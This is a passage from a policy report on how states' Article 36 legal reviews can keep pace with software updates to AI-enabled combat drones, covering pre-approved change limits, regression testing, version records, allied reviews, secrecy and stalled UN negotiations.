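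McKee and Colclough suggest that the army's central lawyers review a base system once, and that lawyers in the theatre of war check later modifications. They also propose preliminary reviews by unit lawyers and a fast-track board for urgent cases. Approving limits for software changes in advance would save the most time. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar when it lets makers of AI medical devices get planned software changes approved in advance. For the wingmen, the limits might allow retraining on the same types of target as long as the error rate for every civilian type stays below 2%. The old model would meet that limit, but the new one, with an error rate of 8% for business jets, would go back to the lawyers.

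Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the expertise to review complex AI, or access to people who do. This is a good reason to let them confirm that an update stays within set limits, but not choose those limits. Small changes can also add up. If each update is allowed to raise an error rate by half a percentage point over the previous version, ten updates can raise it by five points without breaking the rule. Engineers should therefore compare every update with the version the lawyers reviewed.

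Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on each new version, can show whether an update has stayed within its limits. To tie them to legal criteria, engineers would measure errors for each protected type of aircraft, check that doubtful tracks stay labelled "unknown" and confirm that a cancellation still stops an attack. Proportionality is much harder to test this way, because it depends on what a commander hopes to gain from a particular attack. Someone also has to choose the pass mark, since the law doesn't set one. A manufacturer that knows the test tracks can train its model to pass, so the government should keep some of the tracks secret.

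Version records require few resources and make the other solutions workable. Each label sent through the cloud should include the version of the model that produced it. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* notes that modular software already generates simulation and flight logs that reviewers can use, but that frequent over-the-air updates make those records difficult to keep current.

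### Reviews among partners

Partners in a fighter programme could save time with one joint review, but Article 36 leaves each state responsible for its own conclusion. Britain reviews equipment even if an ally has already done so, because countries have different obligations and interpret shared ones differently. Buchan says a buyer is not allowed to rely on the seller's opinion or another state's. If Italy bought the Kizilelma, for example, it would have to conduct its own review, and Baykar would have to supply enough test data for it.

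Partners can share the evidence instead. Britain, Italy and Japan could maintain one library of test tracks and run each update against it once, while each country's lawyers decided what the results meant under its own obligations. A shared library would also contain more tracks of rare aircraft than any one country could record, which would ease the shortage of business-jet tracks.

If Germany rejected an update that Spain had approved, two versions of the model would supply labels to the same cloud. If each label carried a version number, a German fighter could refuse "hostile" labels from the rejected version. The German pilot would then have less evidence, but could still ask for the sensor data behind the label. Partners should agree on this arrangement before a dispute arises, because an air force under attack will be tempted to accept whatever version its allies are using.

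### How much a review can assure

More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Others may review weapons without disclosing it. The rest are probably in breach of Article 36, and an ally that uses their target labels cannot assume a lawyer has examined the software.

Governments have begun to compare their methods of legal review. Fourteen states took part in a British forum in 2015, and officials presented their countries' practices at an Australian-led meeting in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

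Secrecy makes even the known reviews hard to judge. States classify them because they reveal what a weapon can and cannot do. Buchan reports scepticism about whether some reviews are rigorous or take place at all. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states disclose how, when and against which standards they review a weapon, but keep the results secret. An air force could reveal which changes trigger a new review without helping an enemy to fool its sensors, though outsiders would still have to trust that it followed its own rules.

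The evidence may also be weak. Goussac and Liivoja warn that AI systems can be opaque and can fail in conditions missing from their training data, and that normal tests can miss the effects of tampering. Manufacturers own much of the test data and may withhold it as a trade secret. A government has the most power to demand that data before it signs the purchase contract, so the contract should require test results for each type of aircraft with every update.

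Even a perfect review would not settle the largest dispute, which is how much human control the law ought to require. Goussac and Liivoja point out that reviewers can only apply existing law. Changing it is for governments to negotiate, and the UN talks have not settled the question. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes to the text that the expert group agreed in September 2026, and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. The December draft's wording on modifications may therefore have changed. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. For now, each air force has to decide for itself when an updated wingman counts as a new weapon.
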